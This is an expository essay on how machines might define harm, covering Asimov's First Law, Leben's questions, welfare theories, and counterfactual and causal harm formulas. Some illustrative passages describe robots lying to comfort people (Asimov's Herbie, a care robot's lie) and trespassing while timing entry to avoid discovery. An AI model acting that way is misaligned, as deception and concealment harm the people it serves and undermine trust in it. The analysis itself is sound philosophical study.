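# What counts as harm for a machine told to do no harm: insults, lies, trespass, consent and dignity

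## Why "do no harm" is not yet a rule a machine can follow

The First Law of Robotics is a rule for robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A character in his story *Runaround* (1942) recites it in two halves, "a robot may not injure a human being" and "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov introduced the First Law alone in a story of May 1941, and in March 1942 stated it with two lower-ranking laws, on obedience and self-preservation.

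Most moral codes contain a rule against harming people. Physicians recognise a duty of nonmaleficence, the duty not to inflict harm. Many liberals accept the harm principle of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, which holds that a state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. People who live by such rules rarely define harm, because they know roughly what it covers from upbringing and tact. The designers of a machine have to settle which acts count as harm, and they do so, knowingly or not, through the rules they write or the examples and feedback from which the machine learns.

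Derek Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, a book on moral algorithms for self-driving cars, care machines and weapons, grants that the First Law works as a rough guide. As a rule for making decisions, he objects, it is "useless until we define what counts as harm". He then asks whether it is harm to insult people, to lie to them or to trespass on their property, and what to say of acts that violate a person's consent or dignity. (He quotes the Law with "harm" in place of "injure". Little turns on the slip, since the second half speaks of harm anyway and Asimov's own characters swap the two words freely.)

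The Law has other gaps, as Leben points out. Almost any act might lead to harm, so a robot without a threshold of probability could do nothing, and in some emergencies every available act harms somebody. But nobody can set that threshold, or say which of two harms is worse, before knowing what harm is. Machine learning doesn't remove the problem. Leben argues that a machine that learns from human judgments also picks up people's biases and their false beliefs about which acts are harmful, so its designers still need a theory of which data matter morally. Someone who labels conversations as harmful or harmless, for instance, has to decide which label to give a kindly lie.

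Asimov saw the difficulty himself. In his story "Liar!", reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a mind-reading robot called Herbie falsely tells the psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she loves returns her love, and falsely tells an ambitious mathematician that his director has resigned. Calvin later discovers that her colleague is about to marry someone else. When she works out why Herbie lied, she has her colleagues recite the First Law and asks, "But what kind of harm?" One of them answers that it means any kind, and she asks about hurt feelings, deflated egos and blasted hopes. If all of these are injuries, and the robot can detect them in advance, the Law obliges it to tell people whatever they want to hear. A story is not evidence about real machines, but this one shows that defining harm to include every hurt is a choice, and that its consequences include lies.

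### Harm, wrong and the words around them

In the loosest sense, a harm is an effect that is bad for someone. Philosophers disagree about what makes an effect bad for a person and about which baseline to compare it with.

Harm could be defined as a loss of welfare, which means how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* takes three theories of welfare from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Welfare may consist in pleasure and the absence of pain, in the fulfilment of desires, or in having the things on an objective list, which are good for people whether they want them or not. Parfit's examples of what such a list might count as bad include being "deprived of dignity". Someone who equates harm with lost welfare therefore still has to choose between these theories, because degrading treatment that the victim never notices causes no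 pain but could be a harm on the list theory.

Lawyers more often speak of interests. Joel Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* describes an interest as something in which a person has a stake, meaning that the person stands to gain or lose depending on what happens to it. People have an interest in their health even if they do not care about it. But a person can want something badly without having an interest in it. Feinberg's example is a football fan who badly wants the team to win but has not bet on the game.

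An offence is an unpleasant state, such as disgust, shame or annoyance, caused by another person's conduct. It need not damage any interest, but there is no sharp line between offence and harm. According to *Harm*, an encyclopedia entry on the concept in bioethics, a physician whose rudeness irritates patients causes them an offence, and whether it becomes a harm seems to depend on how bad it is and how long it lasts.

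A wrong is an act that violates a duty owed to someone, whether or not it leaves that person worse off. Harms and wrongs often coincide, but not always. The bioethics entry *Harm* maintains that a surgeon who lets a competent patient die because the patient has refused the operation does not wrong him, even if death is a grave loss to him. There may also be harmless wrongs, which wrong a person without making that person's life go any worse. Most of Leben's five questions depend on whether such acts exist and how a machine should treat them.

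Some writers define harm as necessarily wrongful. In his later work on criminal law, Feinberg defined harms as setbacks to interests that result from the wrongful conduct of others, so a setback that wrongs nobody is not a harm in the sense that concerns the law. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, accepts the philosopher Ben Bradley's opposite requirement that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong. Bradley's requirement is the more useful starting point for a machine's designers, because if "harm" already means "wrongful setback", a robot must know which actions are wrong before it can use the rule to find out.

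Consent is a person's voluntary and informed permission for an act that would otherwise violate a right. It separates an operation from an assault. Dignity is a person's standing as someone whom others may not degrade or treat as a mere thing, though accounts of it differ. A constraint is a rule that forbids an act no matter how much good it would do, whereas enough good can outweigh an ordinary reason against an act.

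### Five cases with one robot

The following invented cases, one for each of Leben's questions, involve a home-care robot and the elderly woman it looks after. The robot calls her stupid. It tells her, falsely, that her estranged brother has forgiven her. It goes into a neighbour's flat without permission and touches nothing. It combs her hair while she sleeps, although she has told it not to. Some years later, when dementia keeps her from noticing, it washes her in front of visitors.

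Each case has three versions. In the first, the victim loses something tangible. In the second, the victim is only distressed. In the third, the victim loses nothing and never finds out.

| Case | Costly | Upsetting | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | She believes it, stops managing her own medicines and falls ill | She broods over it for an evening | She has taken out her hearing aids and hears nothing |
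| Lie | She pays for a long journey to her brother, who turns her away | She learns the truth and grieves | She believes it until she dies and does nothing differently |
| Trespass | The robot leaves the door unlocked and a thief gets in | The neighbour finds out and no longer feels at ease at home | The neighbour never finds out |
| Combing after a refusal | The comb opens a healing wound on her scalp | She wakes to find her hair parted and feels handled | Her hair looks the same in the morning |
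| Washing in view | An embarrassed visitor who did her shopping stops coming | In a clear moment she understands and is ashamed | She never notices and the visitors keep quiet |

Nearly everyone counts illness, injury, and the loss of money or help that a person depends on as harm. But this agreement is about the loss, not the act that led to it. If a woman stops taking her medicines because of an insult and becomes ill, someone could accept that the illness makes her worse off while denying that insults are harmful in themselves.

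In the upsetting versions, the person loses nothing tangible. Feinberg distinguishes disappointment at losing something from a "loss" that consists only of disappointment, and he denies that the second bears on harm. Others would say that distress is bad in itself and that an evening of it is a small harm. The dispute is partly about degree, since everyone would agree that distress lasting for months will damage a person's health and work.

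In the undiscovered versions of these cases, there is no loss or distress to measure, so anyone writing a theory of harm has to decide whether the violation alone counts.

### Four views and what they mean for a robot

There are four main views on harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. On the interest view, an act harms a person if it damages something in which that person has a stake. Leben's answer, which counts losses of life, health, opportunity and essential resources, is a version of this view. Defenders of harmless wrongs hold that some acts violate a person's rights over body, home or property even when nobody ends up worse off, so a ban on harm alone would not cover those acts. On the perception view, harm is whatever the person judging the act perceives as harm.

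Whether an undiscovered trespass counts as harm depends on the account of harm. The robot enters the flat at noon and leaves a minute later, and the neighbour, who is at work, never finds out. On the counterfactual comparative account, he suffers no harm, because his day would have gone no better had the robot stayed outside. On the interest view, he is harmed only if people have an interest in controlling who enters their homes, which defenders of the view have to decide. Someone who believes in harmless wrongs will say that the robot wronged the neighbour without harming him, because it was for him to decide who comes in. On the perception view, the visit counts as harm only if observers see him as a victim.

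In a machine, the label may decide how the program handles the act, whereas between two philosophers this could remain a difference over words. Designers might have the robot minimise the sum of harms, write separate prohibitions for harmless wrongs, and let it ignore everything else. Suppose that cutting through the neighbour's flat saves the robot two minutes whenever it fetches the woman's post. If the undiscovered visit counts as no harm and no prohibition covers it, a robot built to save time will take the short cut every day. A constraint against entering homes without permission removes the short cut from the options before the robot compares them.

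Classifying an act as a harm can weaken the protection against it. If the machine weighs harms against benefits, a large enough benefit can justify the act, whereas a constraint holds even when the benefit is large. So the neighbour might be safer if the designers called the trespass a harmless wrong and prohibited it outright than if they called it a small harm and assigned it a weight.

The number can also have perverse effects. Suppose the designers count only the neighbour's distress, at 100 points, and the robot estimates a one in a hundred chance of discovery. The expected harm of a visit is then 0.01 × 100, or 1 point. If the robot waits until the stairwell is empty and the chance drops to one in a thousand, the expected harm drops to 0.1 points, so a rule meant to protect the neighbour favours a robot that is better at avoiding discovery.

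Much of the philosophical literature favors a narrow definition of harm because of the harm principle, under which calling conduct harmful gives the state a ground for coercing people. Each addition to the list of harms may therefore take away some of somebody's freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, because "harm" is used in various senses, anyone who argues from the principle must make clear what the word means in the argument. This reason for a narrow definition is much weaker for a robot, because the rule restricts the robot. A definition drawn narrowly to keep the police out of people's lives could leave those same people with little protection from a machine in their homes. But a wide definition also has a drawback for the person in the robot's care. If every unwelcome remark were a harm for the robot to avoid, it could not tell the woman that she had forgotten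 her tablets.

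## Harm as making someone worse off

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person to the extent that it makes their life go worse than it would have gone without the act. In *Counterfactual harm*, a paper on machine decisions, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call this the most widely accepted definition of harm.

This account is appealing partly because it explains why harm matters. Anyone who cares how people's lives go already has a reason not to make those lives worse, without needing a separate theory of rights. The account also allows for degrees of harm, since a broken hip usually leaves a person further below the baseline than a bruise does. And it suits a machine, because a program that can predict and score outcomes can measure harm as the difference between two scores.

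The baseline is what would have happened without the act, which may differ from how things were before. Suppose a patient has a disease that gets worse every month, and a drug slows it down. After a month on the drug, she is worse than she was but better than she would have been without it. If we compared her condition only with how it was before, we would count the drug as harmful even though it helped her.

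Some philosophers define harm without a baseline. According to Richens and colleagues, Elizabeth Harman holds that people harm someone if they cause pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in. The counterfactual account counts the theft as harm because the winner would otherwise have had the whole jackpot.

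### Theories of welfare

Parfit's three theories of welfare differ on when a person is better off. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, so in their view the home-care robot's lie about the brother's forgiveness makes the woman better off for as long as she believes it. Designers may like hedonism because a machine can detect signs of mood, such as sleep, appetite and complaints. But hedonism implies that nothing can make a person worse off unless it affects her experience at some point. Many people reject this when they imagine a man who never learns he was betrayed, or a machine that supplies pleasant illusions.

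Desire theorists count a desire as satisfied when the world matches it, whether or not the person finds out. The woman wants her brother to forgive her. He hasn't, so that desire is unsatisfied whether or not the robot lies. But she probably also wants to know where she stands with him, and the lie frustrates that desire even if she dies content.

People also want things that seem unrelated to their own welfare, such as the recovery of a stranger in the news, and they want some things only because they are misinformed. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about the person's own life, or only those she would have if she knew the facts. Relying on informed desires in a robot's rules is risky, because a designer could always claim that the woman would prefer the lie if she understood how much the truth would upset her.

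Objective lists often include knowledge and friendship. If knowledge is on the list, the woman loses something by believing the lie, even if she would rather not know the truth. But someone has to write the list and explain to a person who doesn't care about one of the items why she is worse off without it.

The theories agree that the lie makes her worse off when it sends her on a wasted journey, which costs her money, upsets her and gets her nothing she wanted. They disagree about the version she never discovers, so a designer has to choose one of the theories before the counterfactual account can classify that lie.

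### A formula for expected harm

Richens and colleagues turn the account into a formula. They start with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and on background factors that nobody observes. With such a model one can change the action, keep the background factors as they were for this particular person, and work out what would have happened to her. The harm of an action, given its outcome, is then

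h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action the machine took, x is the context, which the action cannot change, and y is the outcome that followed. The default action, used as the baseline, is ā, and y′ is an outcome that might have followed from it. P is the probability of y′, given everything that actually happened. U is the person's utility, a number that measures how well off she is. The sum runs over all possible outcomes y′ and becomes an integral if outcomes vary continuously.

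Taking the maximum with zero counts only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default. Otherwise, a gain in one possible case would cancel a loss in another. To estimate harm before acting, the machine averages h over the possible outcomes.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80 per cent survive. The two treatments reach this figure differently:

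| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives, and would have survived untreated | 50% | 40% |
| Survives, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Dies, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, a treatment's expected harm is the share of patients who die with it but would have lived without it. That share is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason, but they cite no survey of doctors.

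Half of the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, and a fifth are allergic to treatment 2. Richens and colleagues assume these traits are independent, which is how they get a harm of 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2). The harm would be 0.2 if every allergic patient were also robust, and 0 if none were. Survival rates in a clinical trial would be the same in all three cases, since nobody can observe one patient both with and without treatment.

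When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm. The share of patients a treatment harms cannot exceed the share who would survive untreated or the share who die after treatment, whichever is smaller. This is a safe estimate, but in their example it comes to 0.2 for both treatments, so it doesn't show the difference between them that motivated the definition.

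Defining benefit in the same way, as the expected gain over the default, they prove that the expected utility of an action minus that of the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. A machine that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments. To make it prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract harm a second time, with a weight λ that they call harm aversion:

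V = U − λh

Treatment 1 still scores 0.8 and treatment 2 now scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have got. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade doesn't reduce her risk. It rescales or cancels the investment instead. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ, the weight it gives to harm, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by twenty, the most it can, because the expected gain outweighs the penalty. So defining harm does not by itself make a machine careful, and somebody still has to set the weight.

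Richens and colleagues also apply the formula to the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that other researchers had fitted to trial data. Harm here means worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug. Setting λ to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day, and they calculate that a somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the average improvement. These figures illustrate the method, but they depend on the assumption that a curve fitted to trial results describes how one patient would respond to different doses.

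### Agents that ignore counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues argue that a designer can't reliably avoid these problems by training a machine on rewards that punish harmful behaviour, if those rewards depend only on the context, the action and the outcome. They call such an objective factual, and say that all standard machine learning algorithms use one. They want to rule out strictly harmful actions, meaning those for which some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.

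Two imaginary hospitals illustrate the idea behind the proof. In both, half of the patients would survive untreated, and 80 per cent survive with either drug A or drug B. In the northern hospital, everyone whom drug A kills would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.2. In the southern hospital, everyone who dies after taking drug A would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. The expected harm of drug B is 0.1 in both hospitals. An agent with a factual objective sees the same survival rates in both hospitals and ranks the drugs the same way. It will therefore give patients the more harmful drug in one of the hospitals, with no gain in survival.

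The theorem generalises this to any factual objective. For each one, some possible change in how outcomes come about would make maximising the objective lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the machine retrains in the new conditions. The main assumption is that outcomes matter enough to the person that the action alone never determines which result she prefers. This must hold for the default action and at least two others. The derivation also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

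The theorem shows that bad conditions exist, but not how often a machine would meet them. It also needs a restriction that its wording leaves out. An agent rewarded only for taking the default action has a factual objective, yet it never does anything strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm by definition. The proof excludes this case by limiting which actions the agent can choose between. With that restriction the result holds, and it counts against the hope that human feedback on outcomes will always teach a machine to avoid harm. But a home-care robot whose default is to do nothing could fully satisfy the definition by staying in its charging dock.

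### Pre-emption, failure to benefit and the default

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) opens with a passage in which Ben Bradley proposes abandoning the notion of harm. Bradley calls it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants philosophers to replace it with "other more well-behaved notions". He argues that the comparative account faces counterexamples that seem fatal, and that no rival has gained any acceptance. Pre-emption and the difficulty of telling harm from a mere failure to benefit strike him as very serious problems.

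In a case of pre-emption, a second cause would have done the same damage if the first had not. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. On the simple comparison, then, the heart attack did not harm him.

Beckers and colleagues reply that philosophers of causation have already solved this problem. In their definition, one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. To test for this, we change the event and see whether the outcome changes, but we may keep other facts as they actually were. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack, rather than its absence, caused him to be dead rather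 than alive.

They then add a default utility, d, a level of welfare with which to compare the actual outcome. An act harms a person if the outcome o has a lower utility than the default, u(o) < d, and if performing the act rather than some alternative caused o rather than a better outcome o′, u(o) < u(o′). The second condition matters when nothing could have brought the person up to the default. An operation that can only give a dying patient temporary relief leaves her far below the level of a healthy life, but it does not harm her.

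The default utility determines when a failure to benefit someone counts as harm. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the simple comparison Batman harmed him, which sounds absurd. Beckers and colleagues set the default at Robin's welfare without the clubs, because nothing entitles him to expect any, and conclude that Batman did not harm him. If Robin were Batman's caddie and had received new clubs every season, they would set the default higher and conclude that Batman did harm him. Likewise, they hold that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

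Richens and colleagues handle failures to benefit by choosing a default action. If Alice keeps her golf clubs rather than giving them to Bob, the default is that she keeps them, so the harm is zero. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over. They handle pre-emption by tracing separate causal paths. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, they compare the robbery with a world in which Alice leaves him alone and Eve still does nothing, as she did in fact.

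Each team criticizes the other's method. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug and sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, Richens and colleagues' method implies that the doctor caused no harm, which is plainly wrong. Beckers and colleagues also object that letting modellers pick causal paths freely gives them too much room to get the answer they want. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the proper thing to do, so one can compare the prescription with no treatment and find the harm.

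Richens and colleagues also give a counterexample of their own, in which a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. The soldier will die either way, because one enemy marksman will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank and another will shoot him if the officer goes in. But the definition from Beckers and colleagues allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second marksman did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so by that definition the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank. Richens and colleagues think this verdict is wrong, and they seem to be right.

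The list of available actions matters as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, while its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. If the only alternative was to do nothing and crash, the car harmed Bob but prevented something worse, and the manufacturer can defend the choice. But Bob says he would have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him, and once the model includes that option, the manufacturer's defence fails.

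Both formal definitions can give sensible answers to Bradley's problems if somebody supplies the right default. Neither team has a general method for finding it, and Beckers and colleagues regard the room for disagreement as a feature, because people can see exactly what they disagree about. That is a fair reply to the charge that the notion is a jumble, but it leaves much of Bradley's complaint unanswered. In the golf club cases, the default depends on what Alice owes Bob and what Robin is entitled to expect. Anyone who chooses it that way has to know people's duties before calculating harm, which is also the problem with defining harm as a wrongful setback.

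The same difficulty affects the second half of Asimov's First Law, on harm through inaction. If the robot's default is to do nothing, then doing nothing is never harmful, even when the woman has fallen and cannot reach the telephone. If the default is to call for help, the robot harms her by standing still. Most people would choose calling for help as the default for a care robot and doing nothing as the default for a passing delivery robot, because looking after her is the care robot's job.

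Bradley's proposal is also more practical than it sounds. A designer could drop the word "harm" and have the machine record how much better off the woman would have been under each alternative. Separate rules would determine which shortfalls matter. This would change little, since the machine would do the same calculation.

### Harm in a machine's own model

A machine may calculate harm using a mistaken model of the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much an observer can infer about an AI system's beliefs from its decisions. They assume the system acts as if it had a causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

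Like Richens and colleagues, they define the harm of a decision as how far it is expected to fall short of a baseline decision, counting only cases where it does worse, but they calculate this with the system's model of the world. An appendix adds a simplified causal version, credited to Beckers and colleagues, that leaves out the default utility. It covers only cases in which the system took the baseline decision and nothing bad happened, and measures how likely the other decision was to have caused the bad outcome. For treatment 2, the expected counterfactual harm is 10 per cent, measured across all patients. The causal version gives 20 per cent because it includes only patients who survive untreated, one in five of whom is allergic.

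Bellot and colleagues conclude that an observer can infer the system's beliefs about harm only approximately. In the medical example, a system might have accurate survival rates, 50 per cent without treatment and 80 per cent with treatment 2, and still attribute to the treatment any harm between 0 and 0.2, depending on its assumptions about which patients are allergic. Its prescriptions could be the same whatever level of harm it assumed. Bellot and colleagues also assume that observers can record utility as either good or bad, so their results don't settle what makes a person worse off.

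### The undiscovered lie and the undiscovered visit

Suppose that in the undiscovered version of the lie the woman's happiness is 10. If the robot had told her the truth, that her brother has not forgiven her, it would have been 8. With the truth as the default action and happiness as the only thing in the utility function, the harm of the lie is

max(0, 8 − 10) = 0

Now suppose that not being deceived is itself worth 5 to her. The lie still scores 10, but the truth scores 8 + 5 = 13, and the harm is

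max(0, 13 − 10) = 3

Both calculations use the same formula, facts and default, so the verdict differs only because the utility function does. In general, if not being deceived is worth v to her, the harm is max(0, v − 2), so the lie counts as harmful only if honesty is worth more to her than the 2 points of happiness she would lose.

If only happiness counts, greater harm aversion would not stop the robot from lying to her. The robot subtracts λ times the harm, which is zero here, so the lie scores 10 and the truth 8 however large λ is. A robot that maximises this score will lie. The lie is not a harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition either, because on happiness alone the truth would not have been a better outcome for her. If honesty counts, the result under their definition also depends on the default utility, and the lie is a harm if the default is 13 but not if it is 10.

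If honesty has a value of 1, the truth scores 9 and the lie scores 10, so the harm is zero, even though the robot has taken away something she cares about. The account measures whether she is worse off on balance, so the comfort of a lie can outweigh the deception. Designers who dislike this could use the method of separate causal paths, holding her happiness at 10 and changing only whether the robot deceives her. With honesty worth 5, the comparison would be 15 against 10, and the harm 5. But they would need a reason for leaving out the comfort, since it is just as much an effect of the lie.

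If the neighbour's day scores 10 whether or not the robot enters his flat, the harm of the undiscovered trespass is max(0, 10 − 10) = 0. The result is the same for a stranger who naps in his bed and leaves no trace. It changes only if the utility function includes privacy or control over his home. If control is worth 4 to him, his day scores 14 when the robot stays out and 10 when it enters, so the visit does a harm of 4.

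The mathematics allows this, because Richens and colleagues let utility depend on the action itself as well as on its outcome. A person can therefore prefer that a machine stay out even when its visit has no further effects. Including this preference in the neighbour's utility is principled if it reflects something he really cares about. He may have told the robot's owner to keep it out, or turned down money to let it through. A desire theorist can then say that the visit made his life go slightly worse, for the same reason that the lie did. But the evidence has to come from him, and the designers have to keep the value they assign to his preference even when the result is inconvenient.

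It is much less principled to start from the conviction that the visit was wrong and pick a number that makes the harm come out positive. The formula would then add nothing to the conviction. The number would also have to vary with permission, since the same visit does the neighbour no harm if he has invited the robot in. The result would therefore depend mostly on his right to decide who enters, which the language of welfare would only restate.

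Relying on what he cares about raises a further problem. Another neighbour may not care about privacy and may never have thought about robots. For him the term is zero, and so is the harm, but few people would conclude that the robot may walk through his flat at any time without asking. Anyone who wants to call such a visit a harm has to argue that people have a stake in controlling their homes whether or not they care about it.

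## Harm as damage to interests, and a robot algorithm built on it

Whether the indifferent neighbour has a stake in who walks through his flat depends on what an interest is.

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) proposed a definition of harm for use in the harm principle and related it to interests, wrongdoing and the violation of rights. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, quote his broad sense of harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". They report that most papers on harmful algorithms never define harm, and that those that do usually borrow this definition.

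### Interests, passing wants and wrongs

Feinberg's earlier essay divides interests into welfare interests and ulterior interests. Welfare interests are in things a person needs for almost any further goal, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are stable, long-range aims that a person values at least partly for their own sake, such as writing a book, raising a family or building a dream house. A passing desire, such as wanting to go to the cinema, creates neither. A want can become an ulterior interest only if it is fairly deep and lasting, and if the person can reasonably hope for its fulfilment and influence it by effort.

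Ulterior interests depend on what a person wants. If the woman in the robot's care stopped caring about her brother, she would no longer have an interest in his forgiveness, but she would still have one in her health. Feinberg applies the same reasoning to character. A robot whose flattery made her vain and unkind would not harm her, in his sense, unless she had a stake in being a good person or the change damaged some other interest.

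For Feinberg, damage to one interest is enough for harm, whereas on the counterfactual comparative account a gain elsewhere in the person's life can cancel the loss. Suppose one of the woman's main aims in old age is a real reconciliation with her brother, and the lie about him makes her happier but stops her from writing to him. The lie then harms her in Feinberg's sense, however much comfort it brings. But a setback also has to be measured against a baseline, and Diberardino and colleagues read Feinberg as comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On that reading, cases of pre-emption are a problem for his account too.

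They also point out that an algorithm that calculates the best dose of radiation for a cancer patient may damage her body without wronging her. Diberardino and colleagues criticise two earlier works on AI that define harm as a wrongful setback to interests, because they think this definition conflates harm with wrong. The criticism is a little harsh, since Feinberg himself used the narrower definition for the harm principle. Legislators have good reason to prefer it, because whoever wins a job in a fair competition sets back the other applicants' interests, and nobody wants to make that a crime. A machine's designers, however, need the broad sense as well, because a radiation machine should keep damage low even when the damage wrongs no one.

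On either definition, a broken promise may be a harmless wrong. Suppose the woman's nephew promises to put her savings into a company but forgets, and the company then collapses. He has broken a duty to her, but she has more money than if he had kept his word. If money is the only interest at stake, he has wronged her without harming her. A defender of the interest view could answer that he set back another of her interests, that of being able to rely on him.

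The same answer could be given for the undiscovered trespass, but it is harder to defend. Whatever their goals, people need some control over their homes because they need somewhere to sleep, keep their belongings and be left alone. That looks like a welfare interest, which the indifferent neighbour would have too. But Diberardino and colleagues also quote Feinberg's condition that an undesirable thing is harmful only if it is enough to impede an interest, and a robot that crosses an empty flat in a minute doesn't affect the neighbour's sleep, belongings or solitude. The visit is a setback only if the interest is in control itself, apart from its uses. Many people want control for its own sake, stably enough to create an ulterior interest, but the indifferent neighbour does not. For him the visit is probably a harmless wrong, unless someone can show that every entry without permission damages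 a welfare interest.

### Leben's primary goods

Leben's primary goods are close to Feinberg's welfare interests, since both are things people need for whatever else they want to do. Leben leaves out ulterior interests. Someone who burns a novelist's only manuscript harms her in Feinberg's sense, but Leben counts the loss as harm only if it deprives her of life, health, opportunity or essential resources.

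Leben keeps the list short because people disagree so much about what is harmful. Some care a great deal about physical cleanliness, sexual abstinence or religious obedience, while others don't care about them at all, and people who disapprove of an act tend to imagine victims for it. Leben wants a measure that does not depend on who is judging. He takes it from the original position, a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls in which self-interested people choose how to distribute goods without knowing which of the people affected they will be. Someone in this position would care about health, because she will need it whoever she is, but would have no reason to protect televisions, because she may not want one.

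Leben defends the original position as a tool. He thinks morality developed to make self-interested creatures cooperate, and people who don't know who they will be all have the same interests. The list also avoids the utilitarian problem of comparing one person's happiness with another's. If a rich man insists that a $200 pair of shoes brings him more happiness than $200 of medicine would bring a sick child's family, a utilitarian has no obvious way to prove him wrong. Leben's theory counts the medicine, which everybody values, but not the shoes.

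People who could never sign a contract are still covered, because the agreement is hypothetical. Leben asks what people would choose if they were fully rational and did not know their own position, and he counts the goods of young children and people with cognitive disabilities. The woman therefore keeps her claim to protection after she develops dementia.

Opportunity is the broadest good on the list. Leben divides it into a person's own capacities, such as perception, movement and basic understanding, and the external conditions she needs to use them, such as accurate information, freedom to move about and a clean environment. He sees no principled line between the two, so if it is wrong to paralyse someone, it is also wrong to lock her in a room.

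A machine needs numbers for all this. Leben suggests measuring life and health by the probability of survival, which a computer could estimate from records of similar people in similar accidents. He proposes measuring opportunity by how often people with a given disadvantage turn up in a large sample of ordinary activities, such as owning a home or having a career. If 0.01 per cent of the population is blind but only 0.001 per cent of the people in the sample are, blindness evidently restricts opportunity. He puts the restriction at 10 per cent, but on these figures blind people's share of the sample is 90 per cent lower than their share of the population. He admits that the method is crude and cannot separate the effects of blindness from those of discrimination against blind people.

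### The ethics engine

Leben models his algorithm, which he calls an ethics engine, on a chess program. A chess program represents the board, maps the possible moves, gives each resulting position a value and picks a move. The ethics engine represents the people affected and their current primary goods, maps the available actions and their likely outcomes, calculates how much each person would gain or lose, and applies a rule for choosing. Between the last two steps, the engine allows for consent by letting people correct the values the machine has assigned to them.

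His example has two people, Ethan and Sean, and three actions. Each cell gives the person's resulting level of primary goods, with the change in brackets.

| | Ethan | Sean | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 12 | 34 | |
| Action 1 | 3 (−9) | 4 (−30) | −30 |
| Action 2 | 33 (+21) | 48 (+14) | +14 |
| Action 3 | 28 (+16) | 59 (+25) | +16 |

The basic rule is Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum". The machine finds the lowest change under each action and picks the action where it is highest, here the third. Leben prints Ethan's gain from this action as 14, although 28 − 12 is 16. The slip doesn't affect the choice, because with 14 the second and third actions would tie, and his tie-breaking rule would then compare 21 with 25 and still pick the third.

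The machine compares changes because Leben thinks it wrong to make one person worse off in order to improve the lives of others. In another of his examples, one person has 90 units of health and five people have 5 each. One action would bring all six to 30. A second would raise the healthy person to 99 and the others to 10. Judged by final levels, the first action is better for the worst-off. But it takes 60 units from one person, whereas under the second nobody gains less than 5, so Leben's engine picks the second. (The first action also has the larger total gain, 65 units against 34. Leben gives the second total as 16, which is another slip.)

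Subtracting each person's prior state changes who counts as worst off, but not which action is best for a given person, because the same number is subtracted from all of that person's outcomes. In the case of Ethan and Sean, the engine chooses the third action, which leaves Ethan with 28 units, whereas a machine that compared only final levels would choose the second, which leaves him with 33. The engine therefore gives less to Ethan, who started with less. Leben responds to the worry that his method favours the rich by saying that it measures goods such as health, not luxuries. That reply doesn't resolve this case, because Ethan is short of the goods the method measures.

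Designers who use the prior state don't have to find the right default, a task that Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues both left to the person building the model. If the woman has fallen, doing nothing is one more action with a predicted outcome. Suppose she would lose 50 units of health if the robot did nothing, but only 10 if it called an ambulance. The engine calls the ambulance, and nobody has to decide beforehand what the robot owes her. As with the drug that only slows a disease, −10 would be a misleading measure of harm, but the ranking is right.

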